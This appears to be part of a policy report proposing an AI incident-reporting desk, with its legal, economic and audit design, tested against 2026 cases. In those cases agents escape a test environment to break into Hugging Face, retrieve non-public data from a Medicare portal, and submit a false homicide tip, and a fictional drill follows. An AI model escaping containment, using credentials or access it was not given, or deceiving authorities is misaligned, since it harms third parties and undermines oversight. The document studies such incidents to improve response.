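A developer whose agent breaks into a hospital may owe reports to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and perhaps to data protection authorities. Each has its own form and deadline. Engineers will be filling in forms when they should be stopping the agent, or the company's lawyers will hold back every report until all the versions agree.

Chemical plants can partly avoid duplicate reporting. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents at these plants, requires a report within eight hours of an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage. If a plant has already reported the release to the Response Center, it can instead send the board the identification number it received there, which the board can use to find the original report.

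The arrangement covers only federal duties. For many releases the plant must also notify state and local emergency planners, and the Response Center's number doesn't satisfy that requirement. An AI desk would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since states wrote most of the American rules on AI.

California's statute already lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard, and does so, complies with the state's. The October guidance would be a doubtful candidate because it excludes incidents directed by an attacker, while California also requires reports of some harms from stolen models. A federal rule with a wider definition could qualify without new California legislation.

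New York and Illinois would have to accept the same event number, by regulation if their laws allow it and otherwise by amendment. A useful clause in the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has given another agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. With the desk inside CISA, that agreement might not be needed.

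Companies that suffer a cyberattack may have to notify the insurance commissioner of each state where they do business, so the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is planning one central portal. According to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), its working group discussed changes to the intake form in March and adopted a revised plan for the project. Starting with the form is sensible. An AI desk's form would need every item that any participating government requires, plus the date of discovery.

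Europe is the hardest to include. A call to Washington can't satisfy a duty under EU law unless EU law allows it, and Brussels has little reason to let a foreign government hold the first report. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for incident reports under several EU cyber and data protection laws. For an AI incident, the practical course is for the American desk to use questions that match the AI Office's, and for the developer to send the completed form to Brussels itself. The desk shouldn't forward the form automatically, because companies would be slower to call Washington if every call opened a file at an office that can fine them 3% of their turnover.

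Relying on one call also creates a single point of failure. If the desk forgets to relay a report to California, the company should not be penalized, so the desk should issue a time-stamped event number during the call, and that number should prove that the company met every participating state's deadline. A developer that phones within the hour would then meet them all. The fuller written reports would still differ by state, but they can wait until business hours, when lawyers can review them.

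### What a company risks by calling

The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that companies will hesitate to share software flaws through Gold Eagle if doing so exposes them to lawsuits, antitrust claims or bad publicity. Reporting its own agent is worse for a company than reporting a flaw in someone else's software.

The present arrangements in Washington do little to reassure companies asked to disclose incidents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, and within days of the accord his commission was preparing possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes that task force as aimed at foreign states, criminal organisations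 and fraudsters, including corporate ones, so an honest developer is not the obvious target. Still, a company lawyer who reads that the Super Intelligence Force wants immediate disclosure will ask which of these officials will see what the company discloses.

Aviation offers only limited protection to those who report. Besides the waiver for pilots who report to NASA, the FAA generally spares an airline a civil penalty for an inadvertent violation if the airline tells the agency before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and completes a fix that the agency accepts. Under both schemes, operators must still phone the NTSB after a crash, and passengers can still sue.

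The 2015 US law on sharing cyber threat information protects companies that exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses an intruder used. It was due to expire at the end of September 2026, but by mid-November the expiry date had moved to December. Even if Congress renews it, the law would probably not protect the harder parts of an AI report, such as a developer's explanation of why nobody was watching the agent.

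In October the administration took a stern position on liability. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the force's chair, saying of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected the reliance on liability to cause fights over who pays. The administration moved toward offering relief on 12 November, when members of the force recommended that agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer.

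Accounts of the recommendation disagree about whom it would help. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, summarising a Bloomberg report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, presents it as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies when an AI attack overwhelms their defences. CNA's account also concerns victims, specifically operators of critical infrastructure, who might come forward if they did not fear the legal consequences.

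Protecting victims from penalties is easier to defend than protecting the developer from claims. A hospital is often the first to see the agent, and it may hesitate to call if its own regulator could fine it for weak passwords. But the hospital may also need to recover its losses from the developer, and a developer that faces no claims has less reason to contain its agents.

Either version leaves large gaps. Agencies can promise to hold back their own enforcement, but the promise doesn't bind state attorneys general, European regulators or a victim who sues. The 12-month limit is also a problem. If the relief expired in November 2027, a company that had reported frankly that spring could have its report used against it in an enforcement case the following year. A time limit might suit a general amnesty for weak defences, but protection for what a caller tells the desk should last as long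 as the record exists.

Better terms would protect what a company reports without shielding it from liability for any harm it caused. Nobody could use the initial notification, or anything else the caller tells the desk during the incident, as evidence against the company, except to prove a deliberate lie. Regulators and victims could still obtain the logs, emails and engineers' testimony and build a case from those. US aviation law treats the NTSB's accident reports in a similar way.

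The protection should also depend on the company calling on time. According to Hoefer's summary, the AI governance think tank GovAI recommends covering near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing free of legal duties, which is reasonable for near misses because nobody outside the company needs a warning. But when a company's AI agent gets onto someone else's server, a voluntary scheme lets the company decide whether to tell the server's owner.

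### Why silence still needs a penalty

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody outside knows about. Reporting it will cost *R* in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If the company stays silent, there is a probability *q* that somebody else uncovers the incident, and the company then pays *R* anyway, plus a penalty *S* for its silence. On money alone, it reports only if *R* < *q*(*R* + *S*), or:

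*S* > *R* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

If outsiders would uncover one in four unreported incidents, the penalty for not reporting has to exceed three times the cost of reporting. If reporting would cost the company $10 million, the penalty must be above $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which at those odds is enough only when reporting costs less than about $333,000. Very few incidents would fall under that limit at a company selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year.

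Under the formula, legal protection that halved the cost of reporting would also halve the penalty needed. Protection without any penalty fails, because when *S* is zero the company does better by staying silent whenever *q* is below 1 and reporting has any cost. In practice, companies have somewhat more reason to report than the formula suggests, since customers and judges tend to punish concealment more than the original fault, and many companies would report simply because they ought to.

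Raising *q*, the share of incidents that outsiders uncover, has the largest effect. If it rose from a quarter to half, the necessary penalty would fall from three times the cost of reporting to the cost itself. Governments therefore get more from a modest fine and good independent checking than from a huge fine that companies don't expect to pay.

### Finding what companies don't report

Over the summer, AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had found them, CNA notes, which supports critics of self-reporting. OpenAI has since published its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's makers intended. It disclosed six more incidents at the same time, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. That is more than most of its competitors have offered, but a company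 can change rules it wrote itself.

According to AP, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that letting laboratories police their own models weakens independent checks. He also objects to the secrecy that comes with treating model safety as a national security matter. Secrecy matters in choosing a host, because a desk under the director of national intelligence might classify its log. An office that publishes by default, with the exceptions for unrepaired flaws and exposed victims, would be safer.

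Victims, researchers and employees should be able to call the desk, and employees need legal protection when they do. California's statute protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the training computers and notices something odd in the network traffic may not qualify. A federal law could cover anyone at the company, including contractors.

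The auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire by the end of December could check for unreported events. Each quarter, an auditor could randomly draw 50 events that met the desk's reporting criteria from the developer's internal records and look for the matching event numbers. If the company had failed to report a tenth of its reportable events, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it had failed to report only one in 50, the chance would be about 64%, rising to 87% after a second quarter's sample.

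This kind of audit can't find events the company never recorded, and AP points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or drop them. The desk should therefore choose the sample itself, and the company should have to tell the desk when it dismisses an auditor, and why.

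## Testing the procedure on AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents acted on outside organisations' systems without permission. Three of these cases have enough dates to test the draft procedure. In each, no deadline could have made the developer call the affected organisation before it noticed what its agent had done, but a desk with a short deadline could have removed nearly all of the delay after that.

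### Hugging Face, 11–13 July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got past the controls and attacked Hugging Face, which they guessed might hold the answers to the test. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates, in Universal Time:

- 26 May: Agents on an unrelated research task reach the internet and use other people's exposed credentials to post material on Hugging Face. Around the same time, an internal team sees instances of forbidden internet access.
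- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: After an internal service crashes, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. They take it offline.
- 7 July: The tests resume, and early the next day agents reach the internet again.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face, run their own code on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories.
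- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: An alarm sounds at 12:03. Responders start stopping the tests at 17:37.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents left behind, contacts the company, and the two establish the connection.
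- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, so a deadline counted from discovery would have saved no time. The nine-day delay on OpenAI's side came entirely from its failure to notice the incident sooner.

Hugging Face, however, knew of the break-in about a week before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, though sources differ on the exact day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday.

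If Hugging Face had called a desk by 13 July, the watch officer could have asked every registered developer and cloud host to search its records, as for any unidentified agent. This might well have worked, because Hugging Face's own investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The desk could have made the connection to OpenAI a week early if Hugging Face's staff already had that name when they called, or four days early if they found it only by the time of the public notice.

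Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion, so an earlier match would mainly have helped others. OpenAI's agents were still running, and at 14:43 on 19 July, between the alarm and the first attempt to stop the tests, they read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Agents had also used accounts on four other online services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July, and the account owners could have changed their passwords earlier. Hugging Face would also have known whom to ask for records. It had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, and the commercial AI models it first tried refused to analyse them because the material looked like an attack.

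The earlier alarms are harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports them, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The draft tiers would have missed the most serious one. On 5 July the agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's own systems, but responders had found no outside effects. The four-hour entry covers only agents that disable or evade their monitoring. As Hoefer points out, the federal definition of a control incident, published that October, does not require harm to outsiders. The four-hour tier needs another entry for an agent that takes control of any of the developer's own systems without permission.

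Even with that entry, a call on 5 July probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. OpenAI had taken the service offline, so the event would have been level 3, and the desk could not have stopped the tests from resuming two days later. But the event would have been on file when Hugging Face called about an unidentified swarm of agents, and an officer who searched recent reports would have called OpenAI first.

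The problem on 27 June was authority inside the company. The staff on call decided that the test could continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents were doing, even after 5 July. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test or decide to notify an affected party. A desk can't set these rules for a company, but its staff can ask about them in a drill.

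### An Australian Medicare portal, June to September

An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The times are Australian Eastern Standard Time:

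- 19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m.: The agent enters the portal. In the United States it is still 18 June.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia set up for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: Staff find the email in their daily sweep of the inbox.
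- 15 September: Testers confirm the flaw. The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, at 5:26 p.m. and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear about it.

News reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give the delay as 84 days, counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days when both dates are taken from the same country's calendar.

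OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. According to Fischer and Presta, it later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A rule that separates the initial notification from the written follow-up prevents this kind of delay. The email contained little that needed a month's work. It described the flaw in a sentence or two, listed what the agent had read and written, and offered a briefing.

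The agency then lost five and a half days. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, conceded that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it received hoaxes. Yet Services Australia has a round-the-clock cyber security centre, whose analysts were working on the case overnight by 14 September. A watch officer with that centre's number could have reached them within minutes of OpenAI's call.

A conference call would also have shortened the checking. Agency staff spent Monday and Tuesday confirming that the flaw was real, although OpenAI had offered supporting evidence. On 17 September the Signals Directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September. A desk officer would have connected an OpenAI engineer with the agency's analysts during the first call.

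The agent had long since left by then, but anyone else could still have found the flaw. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI knew about it. Under the draft urgency rule, this would have been a level 2 event, so the officer would have telephoned within the hour. The officer would also have warned the health institute the agent had tried first.

The internal relay was slow as well. On 19 September someone in the minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw. The aide suggested getting advice to the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". With a fixed relay list, like the one the Operations Center used after Hope Creek, the security chief would not have had to think of notifying the institute himself.

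The Medicare case was not among the six incidents that OpenAI had by then published with its misalignment framework, because cases that affect a third party go through a slower publication process. An aide who read about the six wrote to ask the agency whether OpenAI would announce the Medicare case too. The draft tiers require a call within four hours of a decision to publish, so the government would at least have learned of OpenAI's plans directly from the company.

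### A false tip to Philadelphia police, July to October

In the third case nobody's security failed. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One of these was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the form for tips. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the dates are:

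- 18 July, 11:27 p.m.: The model submits the tip. The site's filter marks it as spam, so no investigator sees it.
- 28 September: Anthropic discovers the tip and ends the automated test.
- 7 October: Anthropic tells the police, and the two sides meet the next day.
- 9 October: Anthropic publishes a report, and the police issue a statement calling the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

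The actual delay was 81 days, nearly twelve weeks. For 72 of them Anthropic did not know.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying things, signing in to sites or opening accounts on them, giving out personal details, and sending anything that could do damage. They did not bar it from filling in and submitting ordinary forms. An engineer checking the agent's actions against its written limits might have found no violation. The draft tiers avoid this problem because they are based on what the agent did to others, and they count a false report to the police as a danger to life.

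On 28 September, Anthropic could not have known that the tip had gone to spam. For all its staff knew, detectives might have spent weeks looking for a man who did not exist, or questioned a real person by mistake. Under the draft rules, the event would have started at level 1, because nobody could rule out continuing harm and nobody at the police department knew to stop it. One call to the department's control room and a search of the spam folder would have settled the matter, probably in under an hour. It took nine days, though in this case the delay hurt nobody.

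Labels on agents' web requests would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery, because nobody at the department read the tip. A developer could instead have its systems list every outside site to which a test agent had sent anything that day, and have someone check the list the next morning, when a police website would have stood out. Anthropic has added a further validation step to such tests, which may catch such submissions earlier.

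### Where the time went

The table below shows the number of days from the first unauthorised act to the developer's first message to the affected organisation. The published accounts do not give the hour of any of the three discoveries, so each deadline is calculated from noon on the day of discovery.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event began | 11 July | 19 June | 18 July |
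| Developer discovered it | 20 July | 12 August at the latest | 28 September |
| Developer told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September | 7 October |
| Delay before discovery | 9 days | 54 days | 72 days |
| Delay after discovery | Under a day | 29 days | 9 days |
| Latest call, one-hour rule | 20 July, 1 p.m. | 12 August, 1 p.m. | 28 September, 1 p.m. |
| Latest call, four-hour rule | 20 July, 4 p.m. | 12 August, 4 p.m. | 28 September, 4 p.m. |
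| Latest call, eight-hour rule | 20 July, 8 p.m. | 12 August, 8 p.m. | 28 September, 8 p.m. |
| Latest call, 24-hour rule | 21 July, noon | 13 August, noon | 29 September, noon |
| Latest call, 72-hour rule | 23 July, noon | 15 August, noon | 1 October, noon |
| Latest call, 15-day rule | 4 August, noon | 27 August, noon | 13 October, noon |

The three delays total 173 days. Failure to notice accounts for 135 of them (78%). A deadline could have removed only the 38 days (22%) that came after discovery. A desk might also have saved four to seven of Hugging Face's nine days by matching the victim's report with the developer's records. It might also have saved most of the five and a half days that OpenAI's email spent inside Services Australia.

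Shortening the deadline below a day would have made little difference. If each developer had called at the last permitted moment, a one-hour rule would have saved about 38 days, a 24-hour rule 36, a 72-hour rule 32 and a 15-day rule 14. All 14 of those days come from the Medicare case, because Anthropic's nine days would have met a 15-day deadline. One-hour and 15-minute limits are useful for agents that are still active when someone finds them, but the harm to these three organisations had stopped by the time the developers discovered the incidents.

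Three cases are too few for the percentages to mean much, and they probably make the developers look better than they should. The table can include only events that came to light, so it leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet, whose delays are still growing.

### Which duties applied

California's statute, SB 53, was in force throughout. The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original bill, which Newsom vetoed in favour of a narrower one.

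The statute mainly covers injuries and catastrophic risks, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also lists a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls. That comes closest to the Hugging Face case, since the agents did get round OpenAI's controls. However, they did so mostly by exploiting software flaws, which is different from deceiving the people in charge.

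OpenAI then asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face incident and arguably the Medicare portal incident, in which the agent retrieved non-public files. It doesn't fit the Philadelphia tip, because the model used a form open to everyone.

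OpenAI's report of the attack led to an investigation by the EU's AI Office. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. If the attack did count as a serious breach, the code of practice's five-day deadline for a first report would have fallen on 25 July.

The other two cases seem to have fallen under no reporting duty. According to the briefing for the Australian minister, the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications, and the government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. In Philadelphia, the police could complain but cited no rule that Anthropic had broken. The Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure only after Anthropic made that case public.

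### An invented case: Sunday, 03:00

This case is fictional. Early one Sunday morning, a developer finds one of its agents active inside a power company's network. The agent was supposed to be testing software in a closed environment. The right-hand column shows what could stop the response at each step.

| Time | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | An alarm shows the agent sending commands to a machine at the power company. The engineer on call begins cutting it off, which starts the 15 minutes for calling the desk. | He needs an executive's approval, and the executive is asleep. |
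| 03:04 | Eleven of the agent's twelve copies stop. The twelfth is on a rented server and keeps running. A second engineer rings the only number she can find for the power company and gets a recorded menu about power cuts. | Only one engineer is on duty, so he has to choose between containing the agent and telephoning. |
| 03:09 | She gives up and calls the desk. The watch officer issues an event number and asks whether the agent is running, who can stop it and whose systems it has touched. | The developer has never registered, and nobody there has the desk's number. |
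| 03:11 | The officer sets level 1. A second officer rings the power company's registered security contact, says that the report is unconfirmed, and names an account to look for. | The number belongs to someone who left in the spring. |
| 03:15 | The second officer rings the developer back on its registered number, and another employee confirms the report. | That line runs through the network the agent has been using. |
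| 03:17 | The second officer gives the cloud host the exact server and time. The first officer pages the cybersecurity and model-behaviour specialists. | The host's contract doesn't let it suspend a paying customer on the strength of a telephone call. |
| 03:20 | The power company's analyst finds the account in use on an office machine that has a link to the network controlling the substations. | She may not cut that link herself. |
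| 03:24 | The control room supervisor joins the call and agrees to cut the link. | Nobody has settled in advance who decides. |
| 03:29 | The host suspends the server and keeps a copy of its contents. All twelve copies have now stopped. | The host can't tell which of its customers' machines is the right one. |
| 03:35 | The officer alerts CISA and the energy sector's coordinator. The agent got in with a maintenance contractor's password, and the contractor also works for other utilities. | The contractor's office opens on Monday. |

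While the second officer telephones, the first asks the developer the rest of the ten questions. According to the developer's logs, the agent first connected at 22:40 on Saturday. It could have reached anything the contractor's password gave access to, and nobody yet knows whether that included the substations. Because it might have, the officers ask the power company for its control room, which is staffed all night even when the security office is not. If the security contact had not answered, they would have called the control room next.

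The officer's job is to get the supervisor and the analyst on the same line and ask which of them can decide. The officer doesn't advise the analyst to unplug anything, because cutting the wrong connection could leave the operators unable to see the state of the grid, and only the supervisor knows that they can run it safely without the office network. The analyst might hesitate to discuss a contractor's weak password with a government desk if a regulator could fine her company for it.

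The response depends on five links: an engineer with authority to stop the agent, the power company's contact, the control room, the cloud host and the desk's own line to the developer. If each works nine times in ten, the standard proposed earlier for reaching a contact at the first try, all five work on only about 59% of nights (0.9 to the fifth power). If each link has an equally reliable deputy, the chance of reaching at least one of the two is 99%, and all five links work on about 95% of nights. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is less true at three on a Sunday morning, when the deputy is probably asleep too. The desk should therefore make some of its monthly test calls at that hour.

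The specialists join the call by 03:27. The model-behaviour specialist asks whether the agent has left anything that will run later, and at 04:20 the analyst finds a program on the office machine set to run at 06:00. She copies it as evidence, disables it and leaves the machine switched on but disconnected. By 05:10 the logs at the developer, the host and the power company show no activity since 03:29. The two officers agree to lower the event to level 2 and to ring everyone back at 08:00.

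A developer with a 24-hour deadline could have met it by calling at 3 a.m. on Monday, 21 hours after that program was due to run.

The desk can't close the event on Sunday. The contractor answers the telephone at nine on Monday and confirms that two other utilities accepted the same password, though one had already blocked it because of CISA's warning. The desk publishes a short entry that day, which names the developer but not the power company and gives the times of the entry, the discovery and the call. The developer sends its report of the facts on the Wednesday of the following week, within the ten days allowed, with a separate statement from each engineer who was on shift. The desk closes the event once the power company and both utilities have confirmed that they are no longer exposed, and an auditor from outside the developer's response team has checked the developer's logs against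 theirs.
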